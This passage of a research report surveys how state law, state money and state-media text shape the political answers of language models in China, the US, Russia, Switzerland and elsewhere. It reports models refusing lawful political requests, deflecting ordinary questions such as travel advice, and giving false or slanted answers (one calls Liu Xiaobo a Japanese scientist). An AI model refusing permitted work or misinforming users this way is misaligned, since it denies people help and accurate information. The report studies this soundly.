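The appendix also describes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The questions to refuse cover the same 17 political and discrimination risks as the keyword library. The questions to answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A developer therefore cannot satisfy this test by training its model to avoid questions about China.

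Suppose the developer of Tern, the invented chat model, draws the minimum sample of 300 questions from each bank. Tern must refuse at least 285 (95%) of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 15 (5%) of the questions it should answer.

| Tern's behaviour | Refusals among 300 questions it should refuse | Refusals among 300 questions it should answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
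| Refuses everything | 300 | 300 | Fails, because it refuses 285 too many ordinary questions |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | Fails, because it misses 285 required refusals |
| Refuses half of each set | 150 | 150 | Fails on both |
| Just meets both limits | 285 | 15 | Passes |

Tern cannot pass just by being cautious in general, because it must refuse at least 95% of one kind of question and at most 5% of the other. It has to tell the two kinds apart well enough that its refusal rates differ by at least 90 percentage points.

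A developer who wants to pass reliably has to train for a refusal rate above the official minimum, because the result depends partly on which questions are drawn. If Tern would refuse exactly 95% of a very large bank of forbidden questions, it would refuse at least 285 of 300 randomly drawn questions only a little more than half the time. If its true rate were 97%, it would reach 285 in about 98 of 100 draws.

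The developer also writes the questions. The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Reasonable people would disagree about which rule applies to many questions, such as how workers could publicise a dispute over unpaid wages. If the developer puts no such questions in either question bank, Tern can refuse all of them and still pass. The limit on excessive refusals therefore does much more to prevent refusals of ordinary questions about Chinese geography than of borderline political ones.

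### The regulator's own tests

Developers can run all the tests in the standard themselves or hire an outside agency, though Bit Wise says almost none had hired one by 2024. They submit their annotation rules, keyword list and test questions with their application. The authorities then get access to the model before release and run their own tests, which may differ from the published ones. Passing the published tests is necessary for a licence but may not be enough.

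Provincial offices of the CAC often demand higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a company that sells compliance services. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to refuse at least 97% of forbidden questions instead of 95%. NetEase profits when developers worry about compliance, so its advice may be stricter than necessary.

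Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that special teams from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) audited Chinese models, focusing on their answers to politically sensitive questions. They also quote the CAC's account of a campaign against the abuse of AI between April and July 2025, which said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that 360 and DeepInsight had improved the recognition models that block political and pornographic content. BaiChuan's change would affect later training, while the other two companies changed the software that detects forbidden material.

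### Refusals by Chinese and American models

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics that they wrote in June 2023. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, events the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages it had blocked individually. They asked each model each question in up to 100 separate conversations. They tested most of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

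When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models.

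Because a general lack of ability or a cautious business culture could explain some of this gap, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects people in China can discuss publicly. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap between the two groups was much smaller. The paired tests would encourage refusals concentrated on sensitive subjects, but a developer could produce the same pattern by following its own idea of what the authorities want.

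The researchers also repeated the questions in English. The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that Chinese training text isn't the whole explanation. If it were, one might expect far fewer refusals in English, because more English text comes from places without Chinese censorship. Chinese text could still contribute, since a model can carry what it learned in one language into another.

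In a rough comparison over time, Pan and Xu found that a version of ChatGLM from before the Measures took effect refused much less than later Chinese models. But ChatGLM came from an academic setting, and it was the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Measures. The difference in refusals is consistent with an effect of regulation, but it could also reflect a difference between developers. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

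Their tests also do not show exactly where the refusals originate. They queried the models through programming interfaces instead of the ordinary chat apps, which removed some of the surrounding software but did not give them control over everything the companies ran. In manual tests of the consumer services, they found censorship of whole conversations as well as single answers. Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes suggested changing the subject and erased the earlier conversation from the history. The erasure comes from the service, because a model's weights cannot delete a chat log.

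Censorship can also reach harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong. Under the standard, models are supposed to discuss Chinese geography, so the refusal looks more like a developer's mistake or the result of a crude filter than something the state wanted.

### The United States government's evaluations

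The U.S. State and Commerce Departments have also tested Chinese models, asking standard questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions, according to a government memo described in Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). The published results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

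In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The political test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers agreed with misleading party positions, compared with 2 to 3% of the American models' answers.

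These percentages measure how often models repeat party narratives, not how often they refuse to answer. A model that refused every question would repeat none. The evaluation therefore adds evidence about what Chinese models say when they answer, which the refusal tests in the Chinese standard do not measure.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found a larger difference between languages in this model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so these scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. On the expanded set, Kimi and DeepSeek R1-0528 had similar scores in Chinese.

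The Kimi result weakens the idea that a developer installs one set of political answers that works everywhere. Moonshot may have concentrated its political training on Chinese, the language of its home market. The Chinese text used in training could also explain the gap, without any special effort by Moonshot. CAISI's scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

The evaluators had a government sponsor with its own interests. Their announcement about DeepSeek quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The sponsor's interests are a reason to examine the evaluators' choice of questions, and especially how they decided which party positions count as misleading. But their general finding agrees with that of Pan and Xu, who used different questions and measured refusals and accuracy instead.

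### The same request set in China, abroad and in a fictional place

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined which political distinctions models make by changing small parts of otherwise identical requests. A gap between Chinese and American models does not reveal those distinctions. The study tested four Chinese models, four American models and two small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its team is different from the Liu and colleagues who studied distillation.

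The requests were written as if by an ordinary citizen and covered 18 topics, such as the minimum wage, tax reform and online speech. Each topic was set in Chinese cities, in cities in a foreign democracy and in fictional towns. The minimum wage requests, for example, could be set in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or in the invented Riverton and Oakvale. Only the place names and the word for the government changed between settings. The citizen either supported or opposed the policy, and wanted help either with organising other people or with research and writing to do alone. The 18 topics, three settings, two positions and two kinds of activity gave 216 political requests, all concerning lawful, non-violent activity.

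| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused 62 percentage points more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign country. General caution doesn't explain the gap, since the requested activity was the same. Nor does a tendency to refuse political requests that name particular towns. That would have raised refusals for fictional places too, but their rate was close to the rate for foreign places. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

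The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests that expressed a political position without organising anyone (59.7% versus 32.6% on average). They refused even requests to mobilise people in support of the government more often (53.7%) than requests to criticise it without organising anyone (41.7%). Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

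A loyal rally can teach people skills that they could later use to organise a disloyal one. This concern would explain the pattern, but a model could behave the same way without anyone deliberately training the concern into it. A developer might train a model on examples about protests and find that its refusals spread to marches of every kind. The researchers also tested whether the models simply refuse requests about organising anything, by including harmless community events such as a charity book drive. Organising such an event raised the Chinese models' refusals by only eight points, compared with 27 points for political activity, so a general tendency to refuse requests about organising accounts for little of the effect.

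The models also refused more than this theory predicts. They declined about 42% of requests for criticism of the government that did not try to mobilise people, even though censors on social media have often tolerated such criticism. The researchers then asked the Chinese models to classify the requests rather than fulfil them. Three models did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical requests as not mobilising people, a distinction their refusals did not follow closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer broad refusals because allowing too much would hurt them more than refusing too much. The paired tests might not prevent this, since developers can keep borderline questions out of both banks.

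When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of mobilisation was almost the same, at 29 points. The gap between Chinese and foreign settings fell to about 20 points, partly because the models declined differently in Chinese. They redirected the user or gave heavily qualified replies, without openly refusing, in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss many of the cases in which Chinese users don't get help. Counting these evasions widened the gap between settings, but it was still smaller than in English.

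The study also found that models that refuse more often are not necessarily more consistent in their refusals.

American models showed both patterns more weakly. They refused almost none of the requests set abroad or in fictional places but 22.9% of those set in China, and their refusal rate rose by 14.5 percentage points when a request involved organising people. No Chinese law requires American developers to refuse such requests from users outside China. The models may treat political activity in China as dangerous for the user. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, gives some support to this explanation. It found that models were more likely to advise against protests aimed at restrictive governments, even though they described permissive governments more favourably. Whatever the cause, a higher refusal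 rate for requests set in China is not enough by itself to show that Chinese regulation shaped a model.

### How far the overall gap depends on the choice of models

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially reluctant to answer political requests or refuse harmful requests of every kind more often. They matched 58 political requests that would help an authoritarian ruler with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, which suggests the difference is specifically political.

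With only eight models, however, such a gap can easily arise by chance. Of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, about 17 produced a difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243). For the result to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, no more than three could have done so.

The result also changed with the list of models. Without GPT-4o, the difference was 16.8 points, and without both GPT-4o and Gemini it disappeared (minus 0.9 points). When the researchers counted the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B as Chinese, the difference was 13.1 points. How much more Chinese models appear to refuse could therefore depend largely on which American models they are compared with. The place-name experiment avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself.

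### Weights, service software and the law

Testers in the CAISI evaluation ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so the developer's output filter could not have caused the models to repeat party positions, as TechRepublic points out. The higher rate of party narratives in V3.1 is therefore good evidence that some political tendencies are in the weights.

The evidence for refusals is weaker. In the place-name experiment, the two open-weight models refused 14.6 points more often on average when the setting was China. One was the Chinese Qwen2.5-7B and the other was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so the average does not show how much each contributed. Both are also much smaller than the leading Chinese models and may not represent their behaviour well.

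The much larger gap among the four leading Chinese models may be partly due to filters. The researchers left the providers' default system prompts in place and counted a request as refused if the provider's content review blocked it before the model could answer, as sometimes happened with Qwen. This is a reasonable way to measure what users experience, but it combines the effects of the model's weights with those of the provider's service. Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate the two.

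The distinction matters most outside China, where companies build on the weights without the original service. Pan and Xu warn that a foreign business could unintentionally pass Chinese censorship on to its customers. US purchasing rules now call for vendors to disclose changes they made to a model for other governments. This would be hard for a vendor that did not train the model and does not know what its developer changed.

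Even when a refusal certainly comes from the model's weights, it could have several causes. The developer may have fine-tuned the model to pass the state's tests, or removed foreign sources to meet the 5% limit. It may also have trained the model on web pages from which censors had already deleted accounts of protests, or on state media articles. Those pages and articles would affect the model even without the Interim Measures. Liu and colleagues do not identify regulation as the cause, because a model's country of origin also reflects differences in training data, model design and the developer's choices.

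The written rules give more reason than the models' behaviour alone to think that some refusals come from training. They require developers to correct unsafe answers by retraining, and they require the model's output to be tested before a filter can alter it. Developers who comply must therefore change the model as well as the service. To find out how much of a particular refusal comes from those rules, researchers would need versions of one model from before and after its developer prepared for the tests, along with the safety examples the developer used in between.

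## Separating state money from state law and from the available text

A state can pay a model's developer, make laws the developer must obey, or fill the web with text the developer later collects. In China all three may happen at once, so cases where one or two are missing are more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, train on Chinese web pages but do not depend on the Chinese government for money or a licence.

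### State-scripted news in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues examined this case in six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They started with two collections of Chinese text that they could trace to the state. One holds 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed at the central government's direction. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and that Alibaba reportedly built with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

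The first study searched for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web crawls. It counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with an official article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third text. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

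Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of them. Using the same search method for both, the researchers found 12 times as many copies of official text as copies of text from Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio rises to about 41 if the matching documents are compared only with the pages on Chinese Wikipedia itself.

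The second study looked for traces of official text in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because a public dataset does not show what those companies used. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of official text and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models the first half of each phrase and checked whether they produced a near copy of the second half. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, at least as often as they completed the ordinary ones. Models memorise only a small part of what they are trained on, so the low percentages do not mean that the training data held little official text.

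### Training a model on more of it

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta with very little Chinese in its training data. They continued pre-training separate versions on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, or on Chinese web pages that matched neither. Then they used the same English examples to teach every version to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a version given no extra Chinese text.

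After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had the same effect but a weaker one, and ordinary web pages had the weakest. After 64,000 examples, the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country, while the version trained on web pages still answered that it was an autocratic state.

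People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do. If that were the whole explanation, ordinary Chinese pages should have moved the model about as far as the scripted articles did. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with the training text. Answers in English shifted too.

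The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in commercial training. The model received the official articles last, and later text influences a model more than earlier text. A developer who scattered the same articles through trillions of words might see a much smaller change. The study shows that official text can cause a shift, but it does not measure how large a shift such text has caused in ChatGPT or Claude.

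### The same question in two languages

If official Chinese text has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this prediction with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt. The researchers had translated the answers into a single language to hide which was which. For 70 prompts about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 prompts about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

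The researchers then had AI models judge answers to a larger set of 828 prompts about six countries. On China, the answer to the Chinese prompt won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was wider in each company's larger, more capable model. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked, 822 from ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

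### Thirty-seven countries

China might be a special case, so for the sixth study Waight and colleagues chose 37 other countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. One government's media policy can therefore affect much of the text in that language. The researchers gave four OpenAI and Anthropic models about 134 prompts on each country, in both the national language and English.

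Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two differed little, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so languages spoken under restrictive governments don't simply produce more positive answers about politics everywhere.

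Together, the studies make a good case that a state can influence models it neither funds nor regulates. Chinese state spending contributes to this influence, but it goes to newspapers and apps rather than to the developer. State media can also afford to publish without a paywall, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers or sue AI companies for using their articles. Censorship removes many of the pages that would contradict the official ones. The governments may not have intended to influence models. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, reports no evidence of deliberate attempts, though it predicts that governments will try.

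The last step of the argument is still an inference. Nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT-4o without official Chinese text and see what changes. Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in other ways, and some of their languages have few web pages of any kind. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, and they base their case on how well state media control explains the results of all six. The argument is weakest on the size of the effect, because the studies do not show how much of the gap between languages comes from official text and how much from the ordinary opinions of people who write in each language.

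A foreign law can also affect a model without binding its developer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported new figures from the Oversight Board's study, which was run from Australia and tested ten models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of restrictive countries and 14% of requests for criticism of freer ones. When Gemini 3 Pro declined to write flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal law, including laws against insulting the monarch. The model had presumably learned about these laws from its training text. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the political requests, so refusals depended on the model as well as on the laws it had learned about.

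### Newer models

The paper tested models from 2023 and 2024, which their developers have largely retired, so the researchers reran several studies around the time of publication. Their *Model Audit* repeated the Chinese and English comparison with nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. For the cross-national rerun, Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, reports a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

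The reruns differ from the originals in ways that could affect the results. The new *Cross-National Audit* leaves out every prompt that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of prompts and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the two models' results are no longer based on the same prompts. Messing found that newer models complete far more of the official phrases than older ones. But *Memorization Evidence* describes different instructions for the newer models and a limit of 256 tokens per answer, up from 64, which makes the generations hard to compare.

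Comparing a model's answers in different languages can reveal the influence of text, but it misses a slant that the developer has applied to every language. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already so favourable that Chinese could add little. The low figure therefore does not show that it was less slanted than the American models. The *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different companies' models in the same language. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

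### The developer's country and the user's language

In the original paper, DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of prompts. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a private hedge fund, when it released R1. A model can therefore follow a government's positions closely without state funding, though the comparison does not show that state law was the cause.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared the effects of language and developer. They asked two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3) to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues from American and Chinese news. Each model received 36,000 prompts. Another model labelled each text as favourable, critical, neutral or a refusal.

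The study compared the results using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same mix of labels and rises as the mixes differ more. The average divergence was 0.066 when switching the language and 0.056 when switching between American and Chinese developers. Language mattered more on many issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's way of governing, while the developer's country mattered more on most issues about the United States.

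Switching from English to Chinese also had a larger effect on the Chinese developer's model. On issues about China, the share of entirely favourable texts rose from 7.0% in English to 16.7% in Chinese for Llama-3.3, and from 10.9% to 30.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The available text could explain Llama's rise, since Meta has no duty to please Beijing. As with Kimi, DeepSeek's larger rise could come from deliberate training or from more Chinese text in its training data.

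Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 prominent people, including politicians, activists and scientists, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positively the description portrayed the person. They grouped the people by 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union, and compared the average ratings.

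Models differed most on a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Prompts in English, French and Spanish moved models toward the progressive end. The developer's region also mattered. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights and equality, Chinese models were especially critical of people who opposed China, and Russian models were more favourable to people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union.

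Models from the same country also differed. Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan operate under the same Chinese rules, and the researchers compared them in the same language, but Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu aims at the domestic market while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well internationally. If they are right, the customers a company hopes to win affect its model in ways that neither the law nor the language explains. But they did not set out to identify causes, and most of the developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to do so.

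### Refusals by two Russian models

Russia offers a closer comparison, because its two best-known models have different owners. GigaChat belongs to Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which is just over half owned by the Russian state. YandexGPT belongs to Yandex, an internet company that its Dutch parent sold to a group of private Russian investors in 2024. Both developers are subject to the same speech laws.

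In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 156,486 answers that 14 models gave about 2,371 political figures, drawn largely from the same data as the study of 3,991 people. Refusals were rare overall, at 3.3%. But GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often when the person was born in Russia. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which a policy aimed at Russian readers would not explain.

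The researchers sorted refusals by their probable origin. An error message or a text repeated word for word suggests a filter outside the model, while varied wording suggests that the model learned to refuse in training. State-owned GigaChat and privately owned YandexGPT both gave fixed refusals, but YandexGPT was also among the three models that most often refused in varied wording. State ownership therefore did not coincide with more trained refusal, and if anything YandexGPT showed more signs of it.

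This sorting is only approximate. A model can learn to repeat a fixed sentence, and some of the varied refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person. Refusals to discuss people from the developer's own country are also not always a response to the state. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, possibly because Google was worried about election misinformation or its reputation.

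A model can also avoid a subject without refusing. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or praise that at least 80% of the models had included. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such details. But the number of cases is small. The models agreed on an accusation or credit concerning international crimes for only 9 of 57 figures born in China. Most of the models used to set the 80% standard were also Western.

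### Models paid for by states

If public money alone shaped a model's values, the effect should be easiest to see in models that governments paid for. Switzerland's Apertus is the best documented of these. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal technical universities, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. According to Swisscom (2025), CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of computing on AI chips, and the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities, provided funding. Partners including Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, added further support. CSCS (2026) announced a successor, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026.

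*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers trained in the values they wanted, which they set out in a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles. They say the charter draws on neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. Many of the articles would suit a model from almost any country, since they call for accuracy, courtesy, the prevention of harm and human control over decisions. The article on supporting fair group decisions is closer to Swiss political habits.

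The team used the charter during post-training, and only for controversial prompts. For each of these prompts, the partly trained Apertus wrote ten answers. Another model, given the whole charter, scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the articles, then compared the five best in pairs. These scores and rankings supplied the reward. For uncontroversial prompts, the team used a ready-made reward model built on Meta's Llama. A summary of the charter also appears in the recommended system prompt.

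Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, applied the charter, so a Swiss public body paid for values that a Chinese company's model interpreted. Christian found that reward models keep some of their base models' preferences, which is a reason to check whether Qwen's own preferences affected its scores here, for instance by favoring gentler answers about China. The charter's text may have prevented this, and a test on Chinese politics would show whether it did.

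The developers asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article of the charter. Excluding neutral replies, 97.3% of the answers were in favour. Respondents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as the most important and the one on collective decisions among the least important. The team also tested the judge by having Qwen make good answers progressively worse and checking whether the scores fell. Neither the survey nor this test compared Apertus's own answers before and after it was trained on the charter. Outside researchers could make that comparison, because the team published its code, data and intermediate versions of the model.

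Law, some of it foreign, also affected Apertus. Switzerland is not in the European Union, but the developers designed their data filtering to comply with the Union's AI Act. If a website had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, they removed its material, even from earlier crawls. If independent newspapers opt out more often than state media do, a developer who respects opt-outs will end up with a larger proportion of official text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues publish the scripts that prepare the data, so anyone can check whether this happened.

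Germany's federal economics ministry funded OpenGPT-X, the project that built Teuken, a model designed to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Buyl and colleagues independently compared Teuken with other models, running it on their own computers without a company's filter. In French and Spanish, it was a clear outlier toward the progressive, pluralist end. Its makers wanted a model that leaned this way, but the study does not establish whether the result came from the choice of languages, the fine-tuning examples or the model's small size.

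Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council launched TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, in 2023. The project further trained Meta's Llama models on traditional Chinese text and fine-tuned them for office work such as translation and letter writing. Officials wanted a local alternative to models that might repeat mainland China's positions. They pursued this aim mainly through their choice of text, so the natural test would be to ask both TAIDE and the Llama version it started from about Taiwan's status.

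The same year, Academia Sinica, Taiwan's publicly funded national academy, withdrew a small Llama-based model after users found that it gave 1 October, the mainland's date, as National Day. Its maker had trained it partly on mainland material converted into traditional characters. Taiwanese public money funded the model, but it gave mainland answers because the convenient training text came from the mainland. Similarly, in the experiment with Llama 2, scripted mainland news had its strongest effect, apart from simplified Chinese, on answers in traditional Chinese.

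State and company are harder to separate in the Gulf. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, built the model Jais for Arabic and English. The company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and its shareholders include Mubadala, a state investment fund. Buyl and colleagues placed Jais at the far conservative and nationalist end, beside Silma, a model from the Saudi company SILMA AI. Both models were relatively critical of people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups.

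The researchers ran Jais locally too, so its position probably comes from its weights. But they did not trace it to any instruction from G42 or its shareholders, or to a particular training step. Arabic prompts moved other companies' models in the same general direction, so Arabic text is a plausible part of the explanation. Two fairly small models are also weak evidence about a whole region.

### Which causes the cases can separate

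| Model | Money | Law | Language of data | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Private investors and customers | United States | Undisclosed, but probably includes Chinese state media | More favourable to China in Chinese than in English in 84.0% of comparisons |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Private hedge fund | China | Chinese and English | More favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts |
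| GigaChat | State-controlled bank | Russia | Russian and English | Refuses most in Russian and about people born in Russia |
| YandexGPT | Private Russian investors | Russia | Russian and English | Similar to GigaChat, with more refusals in varied wording |
| Jais | Company with state investment | United Arab Emirates | Arabic and English | Far toward the conservative, nationalist end |
| Teuken | German government | Germany and the European Union | European languages | Far toward the progressive, pluralist end in French and Spanish |
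| Apertus | Swiss public bodies | Switzerland, with data filtered to meet European Union rules | More than 1,800 languages, about 40% of the text not in English | Residents approved of its charter, but the survey did not test its answers |

The cases separate the effect of the available text from the effects of state money and state law fairly well. GPT-4o's answers about China change with the language of the prompt, although the Chinese state neither funds nor licenses OpenAI. The cases also show that a model can follow official positions or avoid domestic politics without state funding, since DeepSeek-R1 and YandexGPT did so under private owners.

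The effect of law is harder to isolate. DeepSeek differs from OpenAI in its legal duties, but also in its home market and its mix of training text. Shared law could explain why YandexGPT and GigaChat resemble each other, but so could shared Russian text or their developers' wish to avoid trouble with the same officials.

The evidence for an independent effect is weakest for public money. Teuken and Jais both had state backing and landed near opposite ends of the same scale, so state money does not push models in any one political direction. It might still push each model toward its own sponsor's preferences. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of Teuken with the models of Mistral, a private French company that also works under European Union law. Teuken differed from them in French and Spanish, but it is also far smaller, and its makers set out to give it European values.

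## United States purchasing rules on bias and refusal

Since July 2025, the United States government has attached conditions on political bias to the LLMs it buys. American developers need no federal licence to offer a chat model, and they can avoid these conditions by giving up the sale. Federal purchasing is therefore a cleaner test of money's influence on developers than China's rules, which come from an authority that can shut a service down. A vendor that wants the business could retrain its model, write a separate system prompt for federal customers, or send the agency some documents and change nothing else.

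### Two principles and an exception

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The order allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs developed according to two Unbiased AI Principles.

The first is truth-seeking, which requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

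The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them.

A user may therefore get a one-sided speech on the minimum wage by asking for one. The other half of the exception gives developers more room, because the order told the budget office to let vendors meet this part of the principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Suppose the developer of Tern, the invented chat model, instructs it to describe Varne's independence movement as legitimate. The developer would break the rule by hiding the instruction but would arguably comply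 by publishing it where users can read it, although an agency could still object that Tern is not a neutral tool.

The word "intentionally" also limits the rule. If a model absorbed the left lean that Ceron and colleagues found in training text, but no one intended it to, the ban on encoding judgments would not apply. The requirement to be a neutral tool might, but the order does not explain how to measure neutrality.

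A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period can lose the contract and be charged for removing the model from the agency's systems. The order softens this by requiring the budget office to account for technical limits, avoid overly detailed rules and let vendors comply in different ways.

### What vendors must disclose

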